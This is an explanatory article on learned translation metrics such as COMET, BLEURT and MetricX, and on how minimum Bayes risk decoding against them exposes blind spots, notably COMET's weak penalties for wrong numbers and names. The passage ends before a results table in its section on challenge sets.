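# Errors that learned translation metrics miss, and how optimizing translations for the metrics reveals them

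## How learned translation metrics work and how decoding optimizes them

A learned translation metric is a neural network that estimates how good a machine translation is. It reads the translation alongside the source text, a human translation of that text (the reference), or both, and returns a single number. Researchers train the network on translations that people have rated, so its output predicts the rating a person would give. The main families are COMET, from the translation company Unbabel, and BLEURT and MetricX, both from Google. Older metrics such as BLEU count the short word sequences that a translation shares with the reference, so they can give a good paraphrase a low score. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) gave this as a main reason for adding learned components to metrics.

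Developers first used learned metrics to compare finished translation systems. Now they also build the metrics into the systems. The system generates many candidate translations of a sentence and uses the metric to choose which one to show the user. If the metric misses some kind of error, such as a wrong number, the chosen translations can contain that error, and researchers can read them to find out which errors the metric misses.

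### The human ratings

Most of the training data comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, which runs competitions for translation systems and metrics. Its organizers have collected ratings in several ways.

In Direct Assessment (DA), a rater gives a translation one score from 0 to 100. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) write in *MetricX-24* that the available DA ratings cover nearly 50 language pairs but are noisy, because most raters were not experts and raters used the scale in different ways. To make scores comparable across raters, developers often subtract each rater's average and divide by that rater's standard deviation.

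In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional raters mark each error in the text and give it a category and a severity. A minor error generally adds 1 point to the score and a major error adds 5. Lower scores are better, so a perfect translation gets 0, and one with a major error and two minor ones gets 7. WMT has MQM ratings only from 2020 onwards and only for a few language pairs, because the marking is slow and expensive. In 2024 WMT added a hybrid, ESA, in which expert raters mark errors and their severity and then give an overall score from 0 to 100.

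### From sentences to a score

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) shows most clearly how these metrics are built. It starts from XLM-RoBERTa, an encoder already trained to fill in hidden words in text from many languages. The encoder processes the source, the translation and the reference separately and produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at each of its layers. COMET takes a weighted mix of the layers and then averages over the tokens to get one vector each for the source (*s*), the translation (*h*) and the reference (*r*). It then joins *h*, *r*, the element-by-element products of *h* with *s* and of *h* with *r*, and the absolute differences between the same pairs into one long vector. A small feed-forward network turns this vector into the score. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the squared difference between the score and the human rating.

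The final network receives only the sentence vectors, so a thirty-word translation with one wrong digit may give it nearly the same input as the correct translation. Only an experiment can show whether it does.

Rei and colleagues trained their first COMET models on three kinds of judgement: the amount of editing a person needed to repair a translation, 12,000 in-house MQM ratings of customer-support messages, and pairs of translations ranked by their DA scores. They used regression for the first two and a ranking objective for the third. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (2020) describes a version that predicts DA scores directly, and a version that predicts MQM scores followed in 2021. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) examines these two later versions for errors with numbers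 and names.

BLEURT rates a translation by comparing it with a reference, without using the source text. It feeds both into BERT, an English-language encoder, and a single linear layer maps one summary vector to a rating. Sellam and colleagues had as few as 5,360 rated examples for one of their experiments, so before training on ratings they trained BLEURT on automatically generated data. They altered 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by masking and refilling words, translating the passages into another language and back, and deleting random words. BLEURT then learned to predict the outputs of existing metrics and a logical entailment classifier for about 6.5 million pairs of original and altered passages. Later versions added more languages. One of them, BLEURT v0.2, was also trained on random sentence pairs, because its developers had found that the candidate lists in decoding often contain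 very bad translations.

MetricX is a much larger fine-tuned language model, with 13 billion parameters in the 2024 version. That version takes the source, translation and reference as one labelled piece of text. It was trained first on DA ratings, which cover many languages, and then mostly on MQM ratings. The second stage included some DA ratings because the model otherwise lost accuracy on languages that MQM does not cover. MetricX scores run from 0 to 25 and, as with MQM, lower is better. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes MetricX-25, which replaces the earlier language model with an encoder initialized from the decoder of Google's Gemma 3, a model that generates text. A label in the input sets whether MetricX-25 predicts an MQM or an ESA score.

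Reference-based metrics compare a translation with a human translation. BLEURT is one, and so is the original COMET, which also uses the source. Quality estimation (QE) metrics use only the source and the translation. CometKiwi (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) is the QE branch of the COMET family. MetricX has been able to work either way since 2024, when its developers trained a single model on examples with and without references. Translation systems in use have to translate sentences that nobody has translated before. QE metrics can score these translations, but reference-based metrics need a substitute for the missing human translation.

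### Choosing one translation out of many

A neural translation system assigns a probability to every possible translation of a source sentence. The usual rule for choosing an output is to look for the most probable translation. There are too many possible translations to check, so systems approximate the search. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at each step. Beam search keeps several partial translations at once and extends the most promising.

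However, a translation's probability under the model is a poor guide to its quality. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the German phrase "mit Ansage" means that an outbreak came predictably. Beam search translated it literally as "with announcement", with a log-probability of −2.82. Two human translators wrote "predictably" and "on cue", and the model gave both a log-probability below −18. *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Eikema and Aziz, 2021) adds that searching more thoroughly for the most probable translation makes the results worse, because that translation is often far too short or even empty.

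Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding replaces probability with a metric. Ideally one would choose the translation that scores best, on average, against all the translations that human translators might write. Their distribution is unknown, so MBR decoding lets the system's own distribution stand in for it and draws samples from that. With *C* as the set of candidates, *S* as the set of sampled translations that play the part of references, and *u* as the metric, the rule is

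$$y^* = \underset{h \in C}{\arg\max}\; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{h' \in S} u(x, h, h')$$

where *x* is the source sentence, which a metric such as BLEURT ignores. The metric in this role is the utility function, and *S* is the support set. In words, the rule picks the candidate that, according to the metric, agrees best with everything else the system might have said. If *u* gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the average is simply the candidate's estimated probability, and the rule falls back to the search for the most probable translation. The choice of metric makes the difference.

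The same samples usually serve as both the candidates and the support set. Amrhein and Sennrich drew 100 samples per sentence. They kept only distinct samples so that no candidate could score higher by matching a copy of itself in the support set, and reported that removing duplicates made no difference to their results.

Comparing every candidate with every member of the support set takes a lot of computation. Using 100 samples in both roles means 10,000 comparisons for one sentence. Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, generated 1,024 candidates per sentence, which means more than a million comparisons. COMET reduces the computation because it encodes each sentence separately. Amrhein and Sennrich ran its encoder once per sentence and only the small final network on all the combinations. A metric that reads translation and reference as one text,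 such as BLEURT, has to run in full on every pair. Shrinking the support set also reduces the computation. Eikema and Aziz got better translations from 1,005 candidates and a support set of 100 than from 405 samples in both roles, with 100,500 comparisons instead of 164,025.

QE reranking takes less computation than MBR decoding. The system samples *N* candidates, scores each once against the source with a QE metric, and outputs the highest-scoring one. The computation grows in proportion to *N*, and the method needs no support set. *Quality-Aware Translation Models* (2023) reports benefits comparable to those of MBR decoding. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) combines the two methods by first using a reranker to cut the pool down to the better candidates and then choosing among them with MBR decoding.

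Freitag and colleagues list three things that can go wrong with MBR decoding. The system's distribution may be far from that of human translators. The metric may be unreliable when a poor sample takes the place of a human reference. And the chosen translations may be so different from those the metric was designed for that a high score no longer implies a high human rating. They could test for the first two problems by scoring the chosen translations against human references, and those scores did rise with their strong English–German system. Testing for the third requires human raters, because the metric can't be used to detect its own errors.

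### Why the winner's score is too high

That last worry has a simple statistical core. Write

score = quality + metric error

where quality is the rating that careful human raters would settle on. For a translation picked at random, the error may well be zero on average. For the translation with the highest score it is not. A candidate can reach the top because it is good or because the metric overrates it, and picking the maximum favours both.

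Suppose a system produces 100 candidate translations of a sentence, and the metric's score for each is its quality plus an error. If quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, their variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the highest score averages about √2 × 2.51, or 3.55.

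How much of that is quality? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treat the same problem for reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers from a language model people will prefer. For normal variables like these, the expected quality of a candidate with a given score is the score times

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

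With equal variances the fraction is one half. Of the winner's 3.55 points, about 1.77 are quality and about 1.77 are error.

Selection still improves quality here, since a random candidate would have an expected quality of 0 and even a perfect metric would have reached only 2.51. But the winner's score is twice the actual gain, even though the metric is not a weak one, with a correlation of 0.71 with quality. If the error were half as large (standard deviation 0.5), the winner's score would be about 2.80, and a fifth of that would be error.

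Freitag and colleagues' English–German results show the same pattern. BLEURT v0.1 gave beam search output 26.8 points, a second human translation 37.1, and the output of MBR decoding with that same metric 50.0. Professional raters counted 2.03 MQM penalty points per segment for beam search, 1.57 for the MBR output and 0.39 for the human translation. MBR decoding therefore improved on beam search, but its apparent superiority to the human translation was an artefact of the metric.

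In the normal model, extra candidates never lower expected quality. With 1,000 of them, the expected score rises to about 4.58 and quality to 2.29. Gao and colleagues, however, found that quality can fall. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller models on its judgements, and then selected the answer that a smaller model scored highest among up to 60,000. As they optimized harder, the large model's score first rose and then fell. They point out that independent noise cannot cause a fall, and attribute it mainly to answers outside the smaller model's training data, where the patterns it has learned stop holding. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the smaller model learns to treat longer as better without limit.

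Whether translation quality falls as a metric is optimized depends on how often the metric makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that optimizing a measure can damage the goal when the gap between the two has a long-tailed distribution, so that very large overestimates are not vanishingly rare. Eikema and Aziz saw no sign of overfitting when they increased the number of samples in MBR decoding from 30 to 405, using a trained metric called BEER as the utility function. BLEU scores improved about as fast as BEER scores. But 405 samples is a modest search, and because BEER and BLEU are both pre-neural metrics, the result may not carry over to a neural metric whose errors BLEU does not share.

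### Blind spots

A blind spot is a kind of translation error that a metric penalizes too little or not at all. In the worked example, the metric's scoring error was drawn at random for each candidate. A blind spot instead gives the same undeserved points to every candidate with that translation error, in every sentence. MBR decoding averages over 100 comparisons, which reduces the effect of any one pseudo-reference but cannot restore a penalty that is missing from all of them.

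To see the effect of a larger pool, suppose that 2 per cent of the candidates contain some defect and that the scores otherwise follow a standard normal distribution.

If the metric deducts one standard deviation for the defect, the best of 100 candidates contains it in only about one sentence in a thousand. If the metric deducts nothing, the share stays at 2 per cent however many candidates there are. If defective candidates instead score one standard deviation higher than the others, perhaps because the defect tends to come with smoother wording, the share among the selected translations is about 7 per cent with 10 candidates, 15 per cent with 100 and 27 per cent with 1,000. Drawing more samples exposes the weakness more reliably, and so does any search that can reach higher scores than sampling. This is bad for people who need the translation but useful to researchers, because the selected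 translations contain many examples of what the metric gets wrong.

A metric can correlate highly with human ratings and still have serious blind spots, partly because the errors it misses may be rare. Suppose a metric measures quality perfectly except that it completely ignores one defect. If that defect occurs in 1 per cent of translations and lowers quality by three standard deviations, the metric's correlation with true quality is still about 0.96.

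The candidate translations that decoding searches also differ from ordinary system output. Developers train metrics, and calculate their correlations with human judgments, largely on finished translations from systems that entered WMT. Amrhein and Sennrich note that raw samples are often of lower quality than beam search output and may contain errors that beam search seldom makes. For MetricX-24, Juraska and colleagues likewise found that several types of bad translation were scarce or absent in the WMT data, and they created artificial examples to fill the gaps.

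Correlations with human ratings are often reported for whole systems, but MBR decoding and reranking compare translations of a single segment. On English–German data from 2024, MetricX-25 scored 85.8 on a measure of agreement with human raters about systems and 55.5 on a measure of agreement about individual segments. The two measures work differently, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

Direct tests can mislead in a similar way. In a test at WMT 2021, COMET mostly preferred a correct human translation to a copy with swapped numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich object that a real pool of candidates seldom contains a perfect translation next to a copy with one flaw. The candidates differ in many respects, so the choice depends on how much the metric deducts for a wrong number compared with, say, a clumsy phrase. A metric may prefer the correct translation in every test pair and still deduct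 so little for a wrong number that a fluent translation with the wrong number beats an awkward one with the right number.

Evaluation can hide the problem again after decoding. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues used COMET-22 both to guide MBR decoding and to measure the improvement, and they warn that gains measured this way may not carry over to other metrics. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested whether it helps to score translations with a held-out metric, one that was not used in decoding. They drew 128 samples per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro over 14 language pairs. MBR decoding with MetricX-23 improved the MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.66. Among the held-out metrics, XCOMET-XXL, a large member of the COMET family, rose from 82.3 to 85.5, while COMET-22 fell from 85.2 to 84.9 and BLEURT from 77.3 to 76.6. Metrics tended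 to give better scores to translations selected with related metrics. After a comparison with human ratings, Kovacs and colleagues concluded that neural metrics overestimate the quality of MBR output even when it was selected with a different neural metric.

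## Wrong numbers and names in translations chosen by COMET

To find errors that COMET misses, Amrhein and Sennrich counted the mistakes in translations chosen with COMET in MBR decoding. Earlier work made this approach plausible by showing that translations chosen with BLEU inherit its length bias.

### The experiment

Amrhein and Sennrich trained two small translation models, one from German to English and one from English to German, on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. This was all the text that WMT supplied for its 2018 news task except one web-crawled collection. For each source sentence, the model generated 100 sample translations, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities.

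The same samples then went through MBR decoding four times, each with a different utility function. Two were BLEU and chrF++, older metrics that compare strings; chrF++ counts the character sequences and words that two translations share. The other two were the DA and MQM versions of COMET, wmt20-comet-da and wmt21-comet-mqm. MBR decoding selected from the same candidates each time, so any difference in the selected translations comes from the metric.

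The source sentences came from WMT's 2021 news test, 1,000 in German and 1,002 in English. Neither version of COMET was trained on ratings for this test. Each sentence had at least two human translations. One served as the reference and the other as a comparison, since a sound metric should score two good human translations about equally. For English to German, the two were very close in quality. In *Results of the WMT21 Metrics Shared Task*, Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2021) had professional raters mark errors in four human translations of part of this test. The two that Amrhein and Sennrich used had the fewest MQM penalty points, 0.48 and 0.52 per segment.

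Amrhein and Sennrich first read the translations that MBR decoding chose with chrF++ and with COMET side by side. In several of the COMET translations, a number or name matched neither the source nor the reference. In one of the two examples they print, the German source says that Green left the band in 1970, three years after it was formed. The chrF++ translation was "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970." The COMET translation was "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980." It avoids the clumsy "Already", a word-for-word translation of the German "Schon", but puts the departure ten years too late.

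The other source is an English headline about Mahmoud Guemama's death that quotes President Tebboune. The German translation chosen with chrF++ has both names right, but the one chosen with COMET has "Mahmud" and "Tebboene". The parts of the two translations that Amrhein and Sennrich print are otherwise identical, including a missing case ending on "Patriot", so better wording in those parts cannot explain COMET's choice.

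In the cases they noticed, most samples in the support set had the right number or name. MBR decoding favours what the samples agree on, but it uses COMET to measure agreement, so a correct majority helps little if COMET barely penalizes a wrong number or name. Suppose that 80 of the 100 samples have the correct year, 1970, five have 1980 and 15 give no year, and that COMET deducts *d* whenever two translations do not give the same year. A candidate with 1970 loses *d* in 20 comparisons, and a candidate with 1980 loses it in 95. After averaging, the correct candidate leads by 0.75*d*.

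### Counting the errors

To find out how common such cases were, Amrhein and Sennrich wrote a script that compares the numbers in each translation with those in its source. It reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of the translation's numbers that occur in the source and the share of the source's numbers that occur in the translation. If the sources contain ten numbers and the translations contain nine, eight of which match, the F1 score is 2 × 8 / (10 + 9), or 84 per cent.

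Names needed a different comparison. The script used spaCy, a program that labels names in text, to find the names of people. SpaCy has separate models for German and English, which may not recognize the same names, so the script compared the names in the translation with those in the reference, which is in the same language. These are the F1 scores in per cent:

| Translation | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
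|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 93.24 | 93.46 | – | – |
| Second human translation | 94.83 | 95.66 | 73.73 | 77.66 |
| Beam search | 95.91 | 95.73 | 71.55 | 70.03 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.22 | 93.43 | 67.59 | 62.44 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.88 | 91.37 | 65.14 | 62.50 |
| MBR with wmt20-comet-da | 90.34 | 89.14 | 65.33 | 54.17 |
| MBR with wmt21-comet-mqm | 82.35 | 77.10 | 58.15 | 53.31 |

The human translations score below 100 per cent because the script counts some correct translations as errors, such as "15:00" for "3 pm" or "fifteen" for "15". Beam search probably scores higher than the human translators on numbers because it rewrites them less often.

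Beam search also scores higher than every MBR output, and part of that gap is unrelated to COMET. On German–English numbers, beam search scores 95.91, while choosing from raw samples with chrF++ scores 91.22. Choosing with the DA version of COMET scores only 0.88 points lower than with chrF++, and on German–English names it is level with BLEU. It is weak mainly in translations into German, where it trails chrF++ by 4.29 points on numbers and 8.27 on names.

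The MQM version has the lowest score in every column. On numbers, it scores 8.87 points below chrF++ for translations into English and 16.33 points below for translations into German. The name scores are harder to interpret because even two human translators agree on only about three quarters of the names that spaCy finds.

Because the script makes mistakes, Amrhein and Sennrich checked by hand every number it had flagged as an error in the MBR outputs. False alarms made up about 3 per cent of all the numbers in the sources and translations, whichever metric was used to choose the translations. Genuine errors in both directions combined made up 4.4 per cent with BLEU, 4.6 per cent with chrF++, 7.2 per cent with the DA version of COMET and 16.6 per cent with the MQM version.

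This check is the strongest evidence that COMET's choices contain more wrong numbers, because it rules out the objection that COMET merely prefers freer paraphrases. There is no similar check for names. Amrhein and Sennrich also give no confidence intervals, so differences of a point or two in the F1 scores may be noise.

Oddly, the version trained on professional ratings does worse. According to Freitag and colleagues, Unbabel built it by training a model on DA ratings, then for one more pass on MQM ratings of WMT's 2020 news test. Amrhein and Sennrich note the difference but don't explain it. For COMET in general, they suggest that wrong numbers and names may be too rare in the WMT translations it learns from, although retraining it with artificial examples of such errors only partly helped.

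### How much one wrong digit costs

The counts establish that wrong numbers get through, but they do not measure how much COMET deducts for one. For that, Amrhein and Sennrich devised a sensitivity analysis. They took the human reference as a candidate and made copies of it with one deliberate error each. They then scored the reference and the copies against the same 100 samples as before. With *U* as the MBR score (the average utility against the support set), *r* as the reference and *r̃* as the damaged copy, the effect of the error is

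$$\Delta = U(\tilde r) - U(r)$$

The support set and the rest of the sentence stay the same, so the error alone causes the difference. Amrhein and Sennrich averaged this difference over all sentences that allowed the edit.

Amrhein and Sennrich made four kinds of edit to numbers: adding a digit at a random position, deleting a digit, replacing one digit with another, and replacing the whole number. They made the same edits to people's names, using letters instead of digits, and to randomly chosen nouns. The noun edits are a baseline, since a drop of 0.03 means little without knowing how much other errors lower the score. They ran the analysis on the DA version of COMET, which Unbabel recommended at the time, but not on the MQM version, whose chosen translations had the most wrong numbers.

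The table gives the average fall in MBR score for each edit.

| Edit | Number | Name | Random noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| **German to English** | | | |
| Add one character | 0.047 | 0.054 | 0.255 |
| Delete one character | 0.048 | 0.044 | 0.214 |
| Substitute one character | 0.024 | 0.056 | 0.270 |
| Replace the whole item | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.320 |
| **English to German** | | | |
| Add one character | 0.024 | 0.053 | 0.160 |
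| Delete one character | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.113 |
| Substitute one character | 0.011 | 0.064 | 0.180 |
| Replace the whole item | 0.040 | 0.103 | 0.347 |
| **Average** | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 |

An error in a noun lowers the COMET score about six times as much as an error in a number and more than three times as much as an error in a name. This version of COMET predicts normalized ratings, so the average fall of 0.037 for an error in a number is less than a twentieth of a standard deviation in human scores.

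This order of penalties is the reverse of what a reader would want. A reader can usually correct a noun with one wrong letter, but a wrong digit produces another plausible number, and nothing in the sentence reveals the error. Among the number edits, substituting a digit lowers the score least in both translation directions, and it is also the hardest to spot because the number keeps its length. Replacing a person's name with a different one lowers the score by 0.122 in translations into English and 0.103 in translations into German, less than any one-letter edit to a noun in the same direction.

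A small deduction for one letter in a name is easier to defend, because spellings of foreign names vary and few readers would mind "Mahmud" for "Mahmoud". This reason doesn't apply when the translation gives a different name.

The analysis also helps to locate the problem within COMET. Averaging token vectors could dilute any change to a single word, but it cannot alone explain why numbers affect the score so little, because changing a single noun affects it a good deal. More probably, the encoder gives different numbers similar vectors, or the final network makes little use of the difference.

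Three further candidates served as controls. A second human translation scored on average 0.022 higher than the reference in translations into English and 0.014 lower in translations into German, both close to zero, as they should be. Copying the source sentence untranslated lowered the score by 0.593 in the German–English test and 1.449 in the English–German one. A random, unrelated sentence lowered it by 1.277 and 1.560. COMET thus detects gross failures, but in the German–English test a substituted digit lowers the score only about 2 per cent as much as an unrelated sentence does.

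The second human translation scores higher than the reference on some sentences and lower on others, so the average difference is near zero. The average absolute difference is 0.111. A difference in phrasing between two good translators therefore changes COMET's score by three times as much as a typical error in a number.

BLEU and chrF++ have different scales, so their falls cannot stand next to COMET's directly. Each can be compared with the same metric's fall for a random noun:

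| Utility function | Fall for a number ÷ fall for a noun | Fall for a name ÷ fall for a noun |
|---|---|---|
| wmt20-comet-da | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| BLEU | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| chrF++ | 0.94 | 1.64 |

Errors in numbers and names lower BLEU more than errors in nouns. Amrhein and Sennrich write that the same holds for chrF++, but their appendix shows it only for names. There, number errors lower the chrF++ score slightly less than noun errors. Neither metric gives numbers extra weight. A noun often has several acceptable translations, so the one in the candidate may not occur in the support set, and an error in it then does not lower BLEU. Numbers usually appear in the same form in every sample, so a wrong one loses a match. Numbers also tend to be shorter than nouns, so an error in one affects fewer of the character sequences that chrF++ compares.

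### How the wrong year wins

With the German–English values, a translation with the wrong year can outscore one with a misspelled noun. Suppose two candidates match the human reference, which scores *U*, except for one error each. The first misspells a noun, say "bamd" for "band", and scores *U* − 0.270. The second gives the year as 1980 instead of 1970 and scores *U* − 0.024. MBR decoding picks the second by a margin of 0.246. If such deductions added up, a translation with eleven wrong digits would still beat the one with the misspelled noun.

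Most correct candidates have no spelling mistake and differ from their rivals only in phrasing. We can roughly estimate how often a wrong year would win in such cases from the average absolute score difference of 0.111 between two human translations. Suppose that two candidates are equally good except for the year, and that the score difference due to their wording is normally distributed around zero. The average of 0.111 then implies a standard deviation of about 0.139. The candidate with the wrong digit wins whenever its wording gains it more than 0.024, which happens about 43 per cent of the time. If the year had no effect on the COMET score, that candidate would win 50 per cent of the time.

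Replacing the whole number, which lowers the score by 0.064, reduces the chance that the candidate with the error wins to 32 per cent. With a misspelled noun, the chance is under 3 per cent. In translations into German, where a substituted digit lowers the score by only 0.011, the candidate with the wrong digit wins 47 per cent of the time. Raw samples probably differ from one another more than two professional translations do, which would bring the chance for a wrong digit even closer to 50 per cent.

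So the DA version deducts almost nothing for a wrong digit, and wrong digits should be about as common in the translations it chooses as in the samples it chooses from. Amrhein and Sennrich do not report how many of the samples contained wrong numbers, so one can't tell whether COMET merely failed to filter them out or whether, especially in the MQM version, it tended to favour the samples that contained them.

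### Whether poor samples are to blame

Both probes used samples from a small translation model in place of the human references COMET was trained with. If those samples contain many errors, a candidate differs from each of them in many ways, and one more wrong digit may barely change its score. In that case, the weakness would matter for MBR decoding with COMET but not for evaluating finished translations against good references.

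Amrhein and Sennrich tested this explanation in two ways. They first repeated the sensitivity analysis with the two human translations as the support set, so they made the same edits to the beam search translation instead of the references.

COMET did become more sensitive. The average fall in its score rose from 0.037 to 0.068 for errors in numbers, from 0.068 to 0.123 for names and from 0.232 to 0.360 for nouns. But it was still least sensitive to errors in numbers, and an error in a noun lowered the score more than five times as much. When a single character was substituted in German–English translation, the score fell by 0.041 for a number and 0.410 for a noun.

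Some of the increase may come from the change of candidate, because the second analysis damaged machine translations instead of human ones. But poor samples cannot be the whole explanation, because the DA version deducts far too little for a wrong number even with good references and candidates from beam search.

In the second test Amrhein and Sennrich returned to counting. They let each metric pick, from the same 100 samples, the one closest to the two human translations. They call this the oracle setting, because a real system would not have the human translations. If poor pseudo-references caused the errors, the errors should disappear here. The F1 scores for numbers were as follows:

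| Utility function | German to English, MBR | German to English, oracle | English to German, MBR | English to German, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF++ | 91.22 | 91.91 | 93.43 | 93.64 |
| BLEU | 93.88 | 90.77 | 91.37 | 92.05 |
| wmt20-comet-da | 90.34 | 90.83 | 89.14 | 88.79 |
| wmt21-comet-mqm | 82.35 | 91.35 | 77.10 | 86.01 |

Using human references makes almost no difference for the DA version of COMET, which stays about one point behind chrF++ in translations into English and four to five points behind in translations into German. Its errors with numbers therefore do not come from using samples in place of references.

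When the MQM version compares translations with a human reference instead of with other samples, its gap to chrF++ shrinks. In translations into English the gap falls from 8.87 points to 0.56, and the MQM version even does better than BLEU. In translations into German the gap falls from 16.33 points to 7.63. The rate of 16.6 per cent wrong numbers therefore comes largely from using this version to compare samples with one another, and is much weaker evidence of how the metric judges translations against a good human reference.

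Amrhein and Sennrich conclude that, in general, the oracle setting narrows the differences but both COMET versions still do worse than the string-based metrics, particularly chrF++. The table supports this for translations into German. For numbers in translations into English, however, the four metrics are within 1.14 points of each other, and changing the setting alone moved BLEU by 3.11 points, so these scores don't show a clear difference between COMET and the other metrics.

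On names, the COMET versions score between 64.75 and 65.64 in translations into English, compared with 65.73 for BLEU and 69.54 for chrF++. In translations into German, they score about 56, compared with 60.16 for BLEU and 63.59 for chrF++. But this comparison somewhat favours the string-based metrics, because in the oracle setting chrF++ picks the sample that shares the most characters with the human translations, and the script then checks whether the names in that sample match one of those translations.

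### Why an earlier test had cleared COMET

Freitag and colleagues tested metrics on swapped numbers at WMT 2021. They took Chinese news texts with two human English translations, used one translation as the reference, and damaged the other in various ways. In one variant, they replaced a number with a random one, so that "Around 65 people work at the plant" became "Around 400 people work at the plant". A metric passed if it scored the intact translation higher than the damaged copy, as COMET did.

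They scored each metric as the number of pairs it put in the right order minus the number it put in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. On this scale 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. COMET's MQM version scored 0.993, meaning it put about 99.6 per cent of the pairs in the right order. BLEU scored 0.715, or about 86 per cent.

In MBR decoding the order was reversed, and the MQM version of COMET chose almost four times as many wrong numbers as BLEU. The two results are compatible because the translations in each WMT21 pair differed only in the number, so even a tiny deduction for the wrong number ranked them correctly.

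Two other features made the WMT21 test easier. It used human references, which greatly helped the MQM version in the oracle experiment. It also replaced whole numbers, and in the sensitivity analysis of the DA version, this number edit lowered scores the most in both directions.

*ACES* (2022), a collection of challenge sets for translation metrics, calls the WMT21 setup "overly simplistic" and proposes a test with three levels of difficulty. The first level repeats the WMT21 design. At the second level, the incorrect translation is the reference with a number or name changed, and the correct one is a paraphrase that closely resembles the reference. At the third level, the correct translation is a paraphrase with very different wording. In the paper's example, the reference lists Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna as influences on an album. The incorrect translation is identical to the reference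 except that "Garza" replaces "Madonna". The correct one reads "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though."

At this third level, a metric has to penalize the wrong name more than a complete rewording. This is much closer to the comparison COMET has to make in MBR decoding, although a pool of samples seldom contains a near-copy of the human reference.

### Limits of the case study

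The study covers only German and English, which both use the Latin alphabet, and a translator can usually copy names and digits unchanged. COMET's weakness might be greater or smaller for names that have to be converted to another script. COMET was the only learned metric Amrhein and Sennrich tested, and they say they cannot tell whether the weakness extends to others.

They concede that their translation model was trained on far less data than state-of-the-art systems. A better model would probably produce fewer wrong numbers for COMET to choose. They argue that this does not affect their finding about the metric, and the sensitivity analysis supports them, because in it they inserted the errors deliberately instead of relying on the model to make them. The error rates do depend on the model, so the 7.2 and 16.6 per cent found in these samples do not predict the rates for a stronger system.

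COMET's blind spot may matter less outside MBR decoding. Beam search made few errors with numbers, so COMET has fewer chances to overlook them when it evaluates ordinary system output. However, Amrhein and Sennrich cite tests from 2021 in which research models and commercial systems still mistranslated numbers with beam search. They expect more such errors in unfamiliar subject areas and in languages with little training data.

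While reading the translations COMET chose, they came across other errors besides wrong numbers and names. Some were polarity errors, in which the translation reverses the meaning of the source, and others were nonsensical German compound words. They call this evidence anecdotal and give no examples or counts, so it shows only that COMET can choose translations with such errors.

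## Tests with deliberately damaged translations

The translations that a metric selects contain only errors that the translation model makes. Amrhein and Sennrich found translations with reversed meanings among those COMET selected, but had no counts to report. To build a challenge set, researchers choose an error and collect many translations that contain it. They then check whether a metric scores them below better translations of the same sentences. This requires no decoding, so they can test dozens of metrics on the same examples.

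### How a challenge set scores a metric

Each example has a source sentence, a reference, a good translation and an incorrect one. QE metrics don't use the reference. A metric passes if it gives the good translation the higher score. *ACES*, the largest of these sets, and the number-swapping test at WMT 2021 both use τ, which is passes minus failures as a share of all pairs. Ties count as failures. The pass rate is (1 + τ) / 2, so a τ of 0.5 means the metric passes on 75 per cent of pairs.

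τ depends only on the order of the two scores, but in decoding the size of the deduction matters too. Moghe, Fazla and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets*, therefore added a sensitivity score to an extended study of ACES:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{average}(s_{\text{good}} - s_{\text{bad}}), \qquad s = \frac{\text{score} - \text{mean}}{\text{interquartile range}}$$

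They took the mean and interquartile range (the width of the middle half) of each metric's scores on ordinary WMT translations. A sensitivity of 0.5 means that the error lowers the score by half that range. An earlier version of the measure, from a small challenge set called SMAUG, averaged only over the pairs that a metric had ranked correctly, which made metrics that often failed look better than they were.

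### The sets and their designs

In 2022, WMT's Challenge Sets Subtask invited "breakers" to build examples that existing metrics would get wrong. Its organizers observed that the field knew BLEU's limitations well but not those of neural metrics. Four teams took part. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou entered ACES, with 36,476 examples of 68 phenomena in 146 language pairs. The DFKI set had 19,347 German–English examples covering over 100 linguistic phenomena. SMAUG and a set from Huawei had fewer than 1,000 examples each.

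*DEMETR* (2022), by Karpinska and colleagues, contains about 31,000 English examples translated from ten languages, with 35 kinds of damage graded as minor, major or critical. According to Moghe and colleagues, each damaged translation differs from the undamaged version in only one way, and human annotators checked every example.

ACES also contains pairs of that kind, but in many of its examples the good translation paraphrases the reference or has flaws of its own, while the incorrect one copies the reference with one error. The same metric can therefore do much better on DEMETR's design than on ACES's, much as COMET did at WMT 2021. On both sets, performance varies a great deal from one kind of error to another, and no metric is best for every kind.

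The table gives τ for some of the metrics that Moghe and colleagues compared. The first column covers wrong numbers, names, dates and units, nonsense words and a few real mistranslations. The second covers the ACES category "real-world knowledge", which includes antonyms.

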